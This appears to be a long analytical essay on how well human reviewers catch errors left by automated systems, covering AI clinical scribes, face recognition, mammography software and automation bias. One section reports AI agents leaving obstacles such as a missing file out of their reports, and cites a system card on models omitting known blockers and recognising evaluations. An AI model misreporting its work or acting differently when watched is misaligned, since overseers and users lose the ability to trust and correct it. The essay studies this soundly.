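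The omissions are less conspicuous. In some consultations the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note contained a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice that follows from this diagnosis but left out the diagnosis. Every sentence in such a note can be true, though a doctor who knows how notes normally look might still notice that the diagnosis is missing. But another doctor told a patient to stay off work until the problem was sorted out, and the scribe left this out of the plan, which looks complete without it.

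To catch an omission of that kind, a reviewer needs the recording, the transcript or a good memory of the conversation. The doctor who signs the note was at least there, but a specialist who reads it six months later has only the note. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot in which Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to evaluate 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Accidental omissions were the most common concern, found in 18% of notes. Fox and colleagues themselves found omissions in 15.4% of notes. So doctors can notice missing facts when asked to look, but this doesn't show that they notice them at the end of a long clinic, and nobody knows how many they overlooked in the pilot.

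Even counting omissions requires checking the source. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study that Fox and colleagues mention, by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The percentages have different denominators because invented statements appear only in the notes and omitted ones only in the transcripts.

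The clinician checks don't settle how reliable the 31.3% figure is. Two clinicians reviewed small samples without knowing which findings the models had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors too. Either the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check, and the samples are too small to tell which.

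The wording of the models' instructions mattered far more than the choice of models. For about a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues gave one of the checking models a more lenient instruction, to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file. The model then accepted 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%. The share of notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the full strict procedure and 96.5% under the lenient instruction. The scribes also had no patient records, which many hospitals would supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, the two types of error that a record might have prevented, lowers the main figure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

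Strict checking probably undercounts omissions most of all. The checking models upheld 6.1% of the 1,284 candidates from the search for missing facts, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for invented content. A model can check whether the transcript supports a sentence, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, so models instructed to refute whatever they defensibly could were able to reject these candidates easily. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the most common reason was that the fact wasn't important enough, and in another 10 the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors, against 23.1% here. Additions may therefore have outnumbered omissions more because of the checking than because of the scribes.

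None of this measures what doctors catch when they sign AI-written notes. The closest evidence is a comparison by Bergman and colleagues, a scribe vendor's research team, which Fox and colleagues quote. Across 385 consultations in five countries, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed many faulty notes, but the gap doesn't show how many. Bergman and colleagues deliberately chose two methods of different sensitivity to put a range around the error rate, and some of what the automated reviewer flagged may have been trivial or not wrong. It's also a vendor's study of a single product. The gap is a good reason to test signing doctors directly, by giving them notes with known omissions.

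### Obstacles that an agent doesn't report

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening files, running programs and writing up the result. Suppose a manager asks one to update a sales forecast with last month's figures. The file with those figures is missing, so the agent reuses the previous month's figures, produces a forecast and reports that the job is done. The arithmetic is correct and the chart looks normal. The manager could read every page carefully and still miss the error, because the only sign of it was a failed attempt to open a file, which the forecast doesn't show.

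This resembles an omission from a clinical note, but checking the source documents might not reveal it. The manager might open the sales folder, find that the file has since arrived, and assume the agent used it. The evidence of the error is in the record of what the agent did.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of the two models, reports that in two tests they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety document for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests something worse than forgetfulness. In the card's overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles", meaning problems they had run into and then left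 out of their reports.

The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A firm that switched to them for better results could therefore get less candid reports without its reviewers noticing, and the drop in reported problems would look like progress.

Two tests can't establish how often this happens in ordinary work. They also may not reflect the models' normal behaviour, since GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the same overview, shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects this to make evaluations more misleading over time.

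OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This fix is easy and worth having, but it still relies on the agent to disclose its own difficulties, and people who run the models in other software would need to add similar instructions themselves. The surrounding software could log each failed step and show the failures next to the agent's report, which would depend less on the agent's own disclosure. But the list of failures could be too long to be useful, since an agent may try six approaches before one works, and no one needs to read about the other five. For the sales forecast, the manager would get more use from a short list of the files the task required, with any the agent never managed to open marked.

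### Errors in the set-up

Reviewers often notice an error because one case looks different from the others. If an expenses system applies last year's mileage rate, every claim contains the same mistake, so a clerk comparing claims finds them consistent. A wrong category, a wrong threshold or an out-of-date data source also produces consistent errors. The age limit in iTutorGroup's software was also a set-up error, and the steady rejections it produced would have looked ordinary to the company.

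In Yorke's experiment, a model assigned topics to parliamentary questions, and any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 was referred to a person. This rule referred 36.0% of answers under the default set-up and 0.9% under chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Yorke also reports the accuracy of all the answers and of the unreferred ones, so one can calculate how many wrong answers a reviewer would have received. An answer counts as wrong here if the model's topic differed from the one the human coders had chosen.

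| | Default set-up | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Answers referred, of 1,200 | 432 | about 11 |
| Wrong answers in total | about 365 | about 378 |
| Wrong answers referred | about 239 (65%) | about 6 (under 2%) |
| Wrong answers not referred | about 126 | about 372 |

The model was almost equally accurate under both set-ups, at 69.6% and 68.5%. But one set-up sent about 65% of the wrong answers to review, and the other sent less than 2%. Reviewers could not have caught a larger share of the errors than that. The experiment didn't include real reviewers, who might have caught even fewer by accepting some of the wrong answers they received.

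The referred answers would have given a reviewer little sign of a problem. Roughly half of them were wrong under either set-up, so reviewing them would have felt about equally useful. Only the number of referrals would have differed, and eleven out of 1,200 could easily be taken as a sign of a very good model. The reviewer could not see that the score was close to 1 for almost every chain-of-thought answer, including the wrong ones. To find that out, someone had to look at the scores of the answers that weren't referred, or compare the referral rate with another set-up's.

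Wrong categories can be just as hard to notice. The human coders had filed 60 of the sampled questions under public lands. The eight set-ups gave those questions 480 labels in total, and 440 differed from the coders'. The model most often chose international affairs or government operations instead. A description of what Parliament had discussed, if based on these labels, would have left out nearly all of the public lands questions and overstated the other two subjects. Yet a reviewer who checked the questions one by one might have accepted many of the labels. For example, the coders and five of the set-ups put an MP's 2006 question about a women's refuge in financial trouble under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose social welfare, which is also sensible. The shift between subjects becomes obvious only when someone adds up the labels and compares the totals with an independent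 count.

Running the software under several set-ups and looking for disagreement would have exposed a little under half of the default set-up's errors. The eight set-ups disagreed about 291 questions, including about 174 of the roughly 365 that the default set-up got wrong. On the other 191 wrong answers, all eight gave the same wrong label. All eight used the same model, and to find the remaining errors, an organisation needs labels from another source, such as a sample that people have coded without seeing the model's answers.

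### What it would take to catch each error

Asking reviewers to be more careful would help with only a small part of this problem. The table sorts the five kinds of error by what would have exposed them.

| Error | Could a more careful reviewer catch it? | Would source material help? | Does it need an earlier check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case wrongly cleared or rejected | No, unless a whole group is conspicuously absent | Only if it includes the removed cases | Yes, before the decision takes effect |
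| Case ranked too low | Yes, but perhaps too late | Not if the reviewer reaches it too late | Yes, while the case is waiting |
| Fact left out of a draft | Sometimes, if the gap shows or the reviewer was present | Yes, the recording or transcript | Not necessarily |
| Obstacle an agent didn't report | Rarely | Yes, the record of the agent's actions | Not necessarily, though an alert at the time saves wasted work |
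| Error in the set-up | Rarely, because every case looks alike | Sometimes, with an independent standard to compare against | Yes, before the software runs and after each change |

Some errors belong in two rows. A low rank becomes a rejection if the reviewer runs out of time before reaching the item. A wrong threshold can produce hundreds of wrong clearances that each look like a separate misjudgement, and correcting them one by one wastes effort because the next batch will contain the same mistake.

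A doctor who reads the whole transcript before signing each note loses much of the time that the scribe saved, and most doctors won't do it. A partial check is more realistic. Software could show the doctor the few lines of transcript about allergies and medication, next to what the note contains about them. Those subjects made up the largest group of failures that Fox and colleagues found, with 111 of the 618 findings, and the models judged 71 of those to be of high importance. This check would miss the advice to stay off work. It would also add another upstream stage that can leave something out, because the software might not find the right lines.

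## Are the errors that do reach the reviewer harder to recognise?

Some upstream errors do reach the reviewer. For example, when software matches a traveller to somebody else's passport, the guard can still compare the traveller's face with the photo. But the software has already filtered out the errors it could recognise, so the remaining ones aren't a random sample. If people struggle with the same cases as the software, most of the remaining errors will be hard for the reviewer to recognise, and the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them than in a test on ordinary errors.

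### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating tests. A spectrum effect is a change in a check's accuracy caused by a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) recount in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Researchers came to call this "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed the name "spectrum effect" in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, and Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer it because accuracy really does vary between groups of patients.

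The variation can be large. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, a dipstick test for urinary tract infections had a sensitivity of 92% among 107 patients who had many typical symptoms and a better than even chance of infection, but only 56% among the other 259 patients. The technologists who ran the tests didn't know what the doctors had found, so their expectations can't explain the gap. Presumably the infections in the second group were often milder and left less for the dipstick to detect.

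Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with diseases that doctors define by a cut-off. If diabetes starts at a fasting glucose of 7.0, a small measurement error can hide the disease in someone whose true level is 7.1, but not in someone at 12. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on what proportion of people with diabetes are close to the cut-off.

An upstream stage changes the mix in a similar way, but the direction depends on the arrangement. A filter passes on the targets it recognised, which tend to be the clearer ones, as they were in the Norwegian records. The reviewer is then more likely to have trouble with the non-targets, because the healthy women left in the pile are those whose mammograms looked suspicious. In a residual arrangement, the reviewer gets the targets the machine missed, so the reviewer's sensitivity drops.

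### Obvious and subtle errors

Suppose a document contains 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Software corrects 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. A proofreader working alone would catch 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones, or 84 in total.

However, the software goes first and leaves 18 errors, 4 obvious and 14 subtle. On average the proofreader catches 3.8 of the obvious ones and 5.6 of the subtle ones, for a total of 9.4, or 52%. Someone relying on the 84% catch rate would expect about 3 errors to escape, but 8.6 do.

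Within each group, the proofreader is just as good at catching the errors the software missed as the ones it corrected. The conditional dependence between the two checks (a covariance of about 0.057) arises entirely because both are more likely to miss the same 20 errors.

Now suppose the developer improves the software. It makes a great deal of difference which errors the new version is better at.

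| Software | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Proofreader catches | Catch rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 14 | 9.4 | 52% | 8.6 |
| Corrects 99% of obvious errors | 0.8 | 14 | 6.4 | 43% | 8.4 |
| Corrects 50% of subtle errors | 4 | 10 | 7.8 | 56% | 6.2 |

When the software gets better at correcting obvious errors, the proofreader's catch rate falls from 52% to 43%, yet slightly fewer errors escape. A falling catch rate therefore need not mean a worse system or a careless reviewer. But the improvement helps very little here, because the proofreader would have caught about 3 of the 3.2 additional errors the software corrects. Making the software better at correcting subtle errors prevents far more errors from escaping and also raises the proofreader's catch rate.

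Carelessness can produce the same number. If the proofreader stopped paying attention and caught only 43% of the errors left by the original software, about 10.3 would escape. A manager could tell the two situations apart by giving the proofreader the same set of test errors before and after the software changed. The proofreader's score would fall if they had become careless, but not if the software was only leaving them harder errors.

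The example assumes that the proofreader reads just as carefully when there are fewer errors to find, which real people may not do. Under that assumption, the catch rate can't fall below 40%, however good the software gets at catching obvious errors, because the proofreader still catches 40% of the subtle ones.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition is a good test of this because one setting, the threshold, controls how many errors the software removes. The software scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score is above the threshold. A false match is a declared match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold removes the false matches with lower scores and leaves those with the highest. If the pairs with the highest scores also look most alike to people, a higher threshold leaves the reviewer with errors that are harder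 to recognise.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this with 801 volunteers untrained in comparing faces. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, making roughly 9 million comparisons in total. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people. These thresholds marked off three bands of false matches. From each band they took the three pairs with the highest scores, leaving out twins.

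Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each band and three real matches. The pairs came in random order, and the volunteers rated each on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as "different". Nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, so the results measure how hard the pairs are to judge without the influence of its verdict.

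| Band of false matches | Reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest security (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Highest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | about 21% | 1.24 |

The 10% figure follows from the other statistics Edakoth and colleagues report. Nearly all of the decline comes between the medium and highest bands. At one point they write that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but detection fell from about 91% to 79%. It was the acceptance of false matches that more than doubled.

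The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people can tell two kinds of case apart, separately from how readily they answer "same". Its formula is:

d′ = z(share of real matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The volunteers accepted 67% of the real matches, so d′ is 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81 in the lowest band and 0.44 − (−0.80) = 1.24 in the highest. All three bands used the same real matches, so the fall in d′ comes entirely from the false matches.

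Edakoth and colleagues also report that the volunteers were less inclined to answer "different" in the highest band, as measured by a related statistic called the criterion. This probably isn't a separate finding. The bands were mixed together and the volunteers couldn't tell which one a pair came from, so they are unlikely to have applied a different standard to each. If the share of real matches accepted is fixed, the criterion must change whenever more false matches are accepted.

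The 67% also means that the volunteers failed to accept a third of the real matches. These were difficult, with the lowest scores that still counted as matches at the strictest setting. Even so, a reviewer who could overturn the software's decisions would have rejected many correct matches along with the false ones, which at a border means stopping people who are using their own passports.

#### Differences between the algorithms

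The four algorithms were about equally accurate, and each rejected at most 1% of real matches at every setting, but some produced false matches that were harder for people to recognise. In the highest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm to 1.44 for another. The reported statistics imply that volunteers accepted about 29% of the false matches from the worst of the four and about 17% from the two best. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that organisations consider this difference when choosing an algorithm whose matches people will check.

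The suggestion is sensible, but the experiment is a weak basis for ranking these algorithms. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, which gives a precise figure for those pairs, but each algorithm had only three pairs in each band. One pair of people who look almost identical could account for much of the difference between algorithms. Some pairs appeared in two of the surveys, so the results for the whole of the highest band come from only nine different pairs of faces. An organisation that wanted to compare two products would need to test people on many more of each product's false matches.

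Other features of the experiment may have made errors harder or easier to catch than they are in real use. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably catch more errors among typical pairs. The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, whereas the images in real use are often worse. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers readier to answer "different" than a guard who sees almost only honest travellers.

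#### Are strict settings a risk?

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human oversight less effective and so increase the risk in high-security uses such as law enforcement. Reviewers' error rates do rise under strict settings, but these settings also produce far fewer false matches for reviewers to miss.

The table below applies the experiment's acceptance rates for each band to 10 million comparisons between different people. The experiment didn't test any false matches scoring above the one-in-a-million threshold, so the table assumes that reviewers accept all of them.

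| Setting | False matches produced | False matches reviewers accept | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 890 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 120 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 30 | 29% |

The reviewers' miss rate triples between the loosest and strictest settings, but the number of false matches they miss falls by about 97%. Even a reviewer who approved everything at the strictest setting would let through only 100 false matches. Reviewers miss about 30 of these, and they would have missed the same ones at the loosest setting, because any pair that passes a high threshold also passes a low one. The miss rate rises because the strict setting removes the easy pairs and leaves the hard ones, just as the better software removed the obvious errors from the document.

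The warning is more persuasive for searches of large databases. When a border gate compares a traveller with one passport, a setting of 1 in 1,000 gives an impostor about one chance in a thousand of passing. When the police compare a photograph with 100,000 faces, even a setting of 1 in 100,000 will produce about one false match per search, on average, if the person isn't in the database. That false match is of the kind people find hardest. Loosening the setting wouldn't help, since at 1 in 1,000 the same search would produce about 100 false matches. But an investigator should put less trust in a colleague's opinion that the two faces look the same, because the software chose that face for its resemblance.

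In an older study of such searches, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked people to look for a target face in lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, notably worse than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. Searching a list is harder than judging a single pair, so the software's choice of lookalikes may explain only part of the difference. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

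### When the remaining errors are easy for a person

The reviewer's catch rate falls only if the reviewer and the machine tend to miss the same errors. In the earlier example of a document with 100 errors, the original software misses 4 of one group of 80 and 14 of the other 20. A new proofreader working alone also catches 84 errors, but a different mix, with 65 from the group of 80 and 19 from the group of 20. This proofreader will catch about 16.5 of the 18 errors the software leaves, or 92%, so only 1.5 will escape instead of 8.6, even though neither check catches more errors on its own than before.

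Face recognition software makes some mistakes that a human reviewer would easily recognise. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, digitally altered photographs so that the person appeared to be of a different sex or race, then asked six commercial systems to compare each one with an ordinary photograph of the same person. The system that did best on standard tests, with six errors in 700 trials, reported a match for every man whose face had been altered to look female. A human reviewer would reject such a pair at once. Hancock and colleagues point out that the software wasn't necessarily wrong, since the underlying face was the same. But a system that isn't sensitive to differences obvious to people could also match two different people whom a reviewer would easily tell apart.

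On ordinary photographs, people and software overlap only partly in which pairs they find difficult. Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41 between the systems' scores and human accuracy for pairs showing the same person, and 0.27 for pairs showing different people. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, likewise found that 177 people and 10 algorithms tended to agree about which same-person pairs looked alike, but disagreed strikingly about pairs of different people. This may be why the untrained volunteers still caught nearly four in five of the false matches in the highest band. Stricter settings made the pairs harder for them, but much less than they would have if people and software judged faces the same way.

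Differences of this kind make even a weaker judge useful. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged each of 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces with an algorithm's scores. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average usually beat the algorithm alone if the person scored no more than about 0.09 below it, so someone who scored 0.855 could improve on an algorithm that scored 0.947. But those people had rated every pair independently, which a reviewer in a filter arrangement can't do.

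How easily a reviewer can recognise an error also depends on the kind of error. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, argue that software often misses a real match for reasons a person can easily spot, such as a mask, an injury or a poor image, while false matches from a strict system are likely to involve two people who look alike. A guard who deals with travellers turned away by an automatic gate may therefore have a much easier job than one who looks for impostors among those it let through, though they didn't test this directly. People also don't always correct errors that are easy to recognise. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people who had seen the system's decision often failed to correct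 its errors, even on pairs that about nine in ten people or more judge correctly unaided.

In written work, the errors a machine misses may differ in type from those it catches without being harder for people to recognise. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper, so an editor who relied on these systems together would have only omissions left to find.

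Human reviewers don't necessarily share AI judges' tendency to miss omissions more than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which found this tendency in AI judges checking clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, though only about a quarter to a third of either type. If the same were true of physicians reviewing notes that an AI had already checked, their catch rate wouldn't fall just because more of the remaining errors were omissions.

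## Do people judge differently after a machine has gone first?

A radiologist may judge the same mammogram differently depending on what software did first. If the software has changed how common cancer is among the mammograms to be read, the radiologist may become more or less ready to suspect it. A radiologist who can also see the software's result may follow or dismiss it too readily. These changes in behaviour are in addition to the spectrum effect.

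### Searching for rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1 in 100 did, they missed about 30%. This tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it also occurs in simpler searches, such as looking for a T among Ls, and affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

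Detection may be even worse for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them from non-targets, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found clear support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "no target", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) didn't change reliably. Someone with a stricter standard misses more targets but raises fewer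 false alarms. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues still expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

Some of these misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who rarely see a target start answering too quickly, and that they catch many of their own misses if they can correct their answers. Rarity also doesn't always lead to more misses. In an experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss rare lesions more often than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

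The most realistic test with professionals is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. That raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

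The session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. A stricter standard for reporting cancer in the clinic doesn't fully explain it, because the error rates imply that the radiologists also told cancers from healthy tissue better in the session (a d′ of 1.79, compared with 1.37 in the clinic). A change in standard large enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would, on its own, have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. The rest of the drop may be noise, since there were only 50 cancers, or the radiologists may have found it easier to concentrate away from the clinic.

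### How upstream stages change prevalence

When a machine filters out cases first, targets become more common among the cases a person sees. Clearing 70% of the Norwegian mammograms would have roughly tripled the share with cancer among the rest. The prevalence effect predicts that radiologists would then catch a larger share of the cancers that reached them, but also raise more false alarms about the healthy women in that group. The extra cancers caught could make up for some of those the filter had removed.

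The prediction for a residual arrangement is the opposite. If software corrects 150 of the 200 mistakes in a document, the proofreader comes across mistakes only a quarter as often and will probably become slower to suspect one. The remaining mistakes are also harder to catch, but even without that difference, the proofreader should miss a larger share of them and make fewer unnecessary corrections. Better software would strengthen this effect by making mistakes even rarer.

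The experiments don't show how large either effect would be. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift grew steadily with the gap in prevalence. On that trend, the Norwegian increase in prevalence, from 0.77% to 2.3%, would produce less than a twentieth of the average shift. But those studies compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time, and few tested prevalences below 1%, where the baggage game suggests that detection can change a great deal.

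Rarity can have the opposite effect when people don't find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. A proofreader who has stopped finding spelling mistakes might similarly start objecting to harmless phrases. In visual searches, though, withholding feedback has mostly weakened or removed the prevalence effect rather than reversed it. Since many reviewers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, rarity may affect them less than it affects people in experiments that give feedback after every answer.

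### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors go unnoticed. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has marked nothing, signs the report without looking closely and misses a small tumour.

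Researchers can test whether a machine's answer sways people by planting errors in its output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps overstate the harm from bad advice, because the higher figures include mammograms on which good advice helped. Real products are also wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

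A more informative test has the same people judge the same cases with and without the machine. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British screening readers did this with 60 mammograms. For cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Presumably, the readers searched less thoroughly when using the software or took the missing mark as a sign that the woman was healthy. The study was small and deliberately included many software errors. Still, a drop like this would be especially damaging where the reviewer's whole job is to find what the machine missed.

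People also defer to one another. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

A fluent draft may have a similar influence. In the 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

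In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained an error. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four doctors per draft edited something else and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

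The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many of these errors the drafts caused. Some doctors might have missed the child's illness even without seeing a draft. But a doctor writing from scratch would have been unlikely to misspell the medicine's name in that particular way.

Reviewers do much better with some kinds of machine error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which readers can spot more easily than plausible advice for the wrong illness.

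### Overruling the machine when it is right

People can also give a machine's output too little weight. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was AI software for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The second readers could see the first reader's marks on the images and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. They had the final say.

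The final decisions caught 90.7% of the cancers when a radiologist read first and 85.2% when the software did. On its own, the software was about as sensitive (83.6%) as the radiologists (84.3% on average), so the gap seems to have arisen at the second reading. Second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed, but they also dismissed 13 that had been correctly marked, all of them by the software. If the cancers were split evenly between the two halves, accepting those 13 marks would have raised the final sensitivity from 85.2% to about 92%.

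Sossavi and colleagues give no confidence interval for the gap between 85.2% and 90.7%. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range from about 1 point in the software's favour to 12 points against it, so the gap could be due to chance.

The second readers' scepticism also did some good, because the software raised many false alarms and they corrected its errors more readily than a colleague's. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software had read first, mainly because second readers dismissed its false alarms. They rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Final specificity was still lower after the software, at 79.5% compared with 83.6% after a colleague.

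These readers worked in unusual conditions. Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Applied to an ordinary screening population, their decisions would have meant recalling 17% to 21% of women, several times the rate in Norway.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a much larger British study, tested how people settle disagreements with software. It drew on the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, of which 45,602 remained after exclusions. The study compared the original pair of human readings with a pair in which Google's software replaced the second reader. When a centre's rules required arbitration, two readers looked at the mammogram together, with both earlier opinions in front of them, and decided whether to recall the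 woman. Twenty-two readers took part in 8,732 arbitrations, none of which affected the women's care.

The arbitrators removed most of the software's false alarms, overruling it on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. But they also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen, three years later.

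The table shows how many cancers had at least one of the two first opinions in favour of recall, and how many still had a decision to recall after any arbitration. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

| When the cancer was found | Two humans: before arbitration | Two humans: after | Human and software: before arbitration | Human and software: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
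| At the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

When software replaced one of the two human readers, the number of cancers diagnosed later that at least one reader had flagged early rose from 51 to 124. Arbitration then removed nearly all of this advantage. After arbitration, the decision was still to recall the patient in 21 of the 51 cases with two human readers (41%), but in only 31 of the 124 with a human and the software (25%).

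*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes the 93 decisions as mistakes and calls for research on building trust among experts. Xi and Golden both work for Google, which developed the software. But in 84 of the 93 cases, Warren and colleagues could compare the software's marks with the cancer's location, and in 36 of those the software had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue was right about that spot. Recalling the woman might have led to an early diagnosis by luck, or it might have falsely reassured her.

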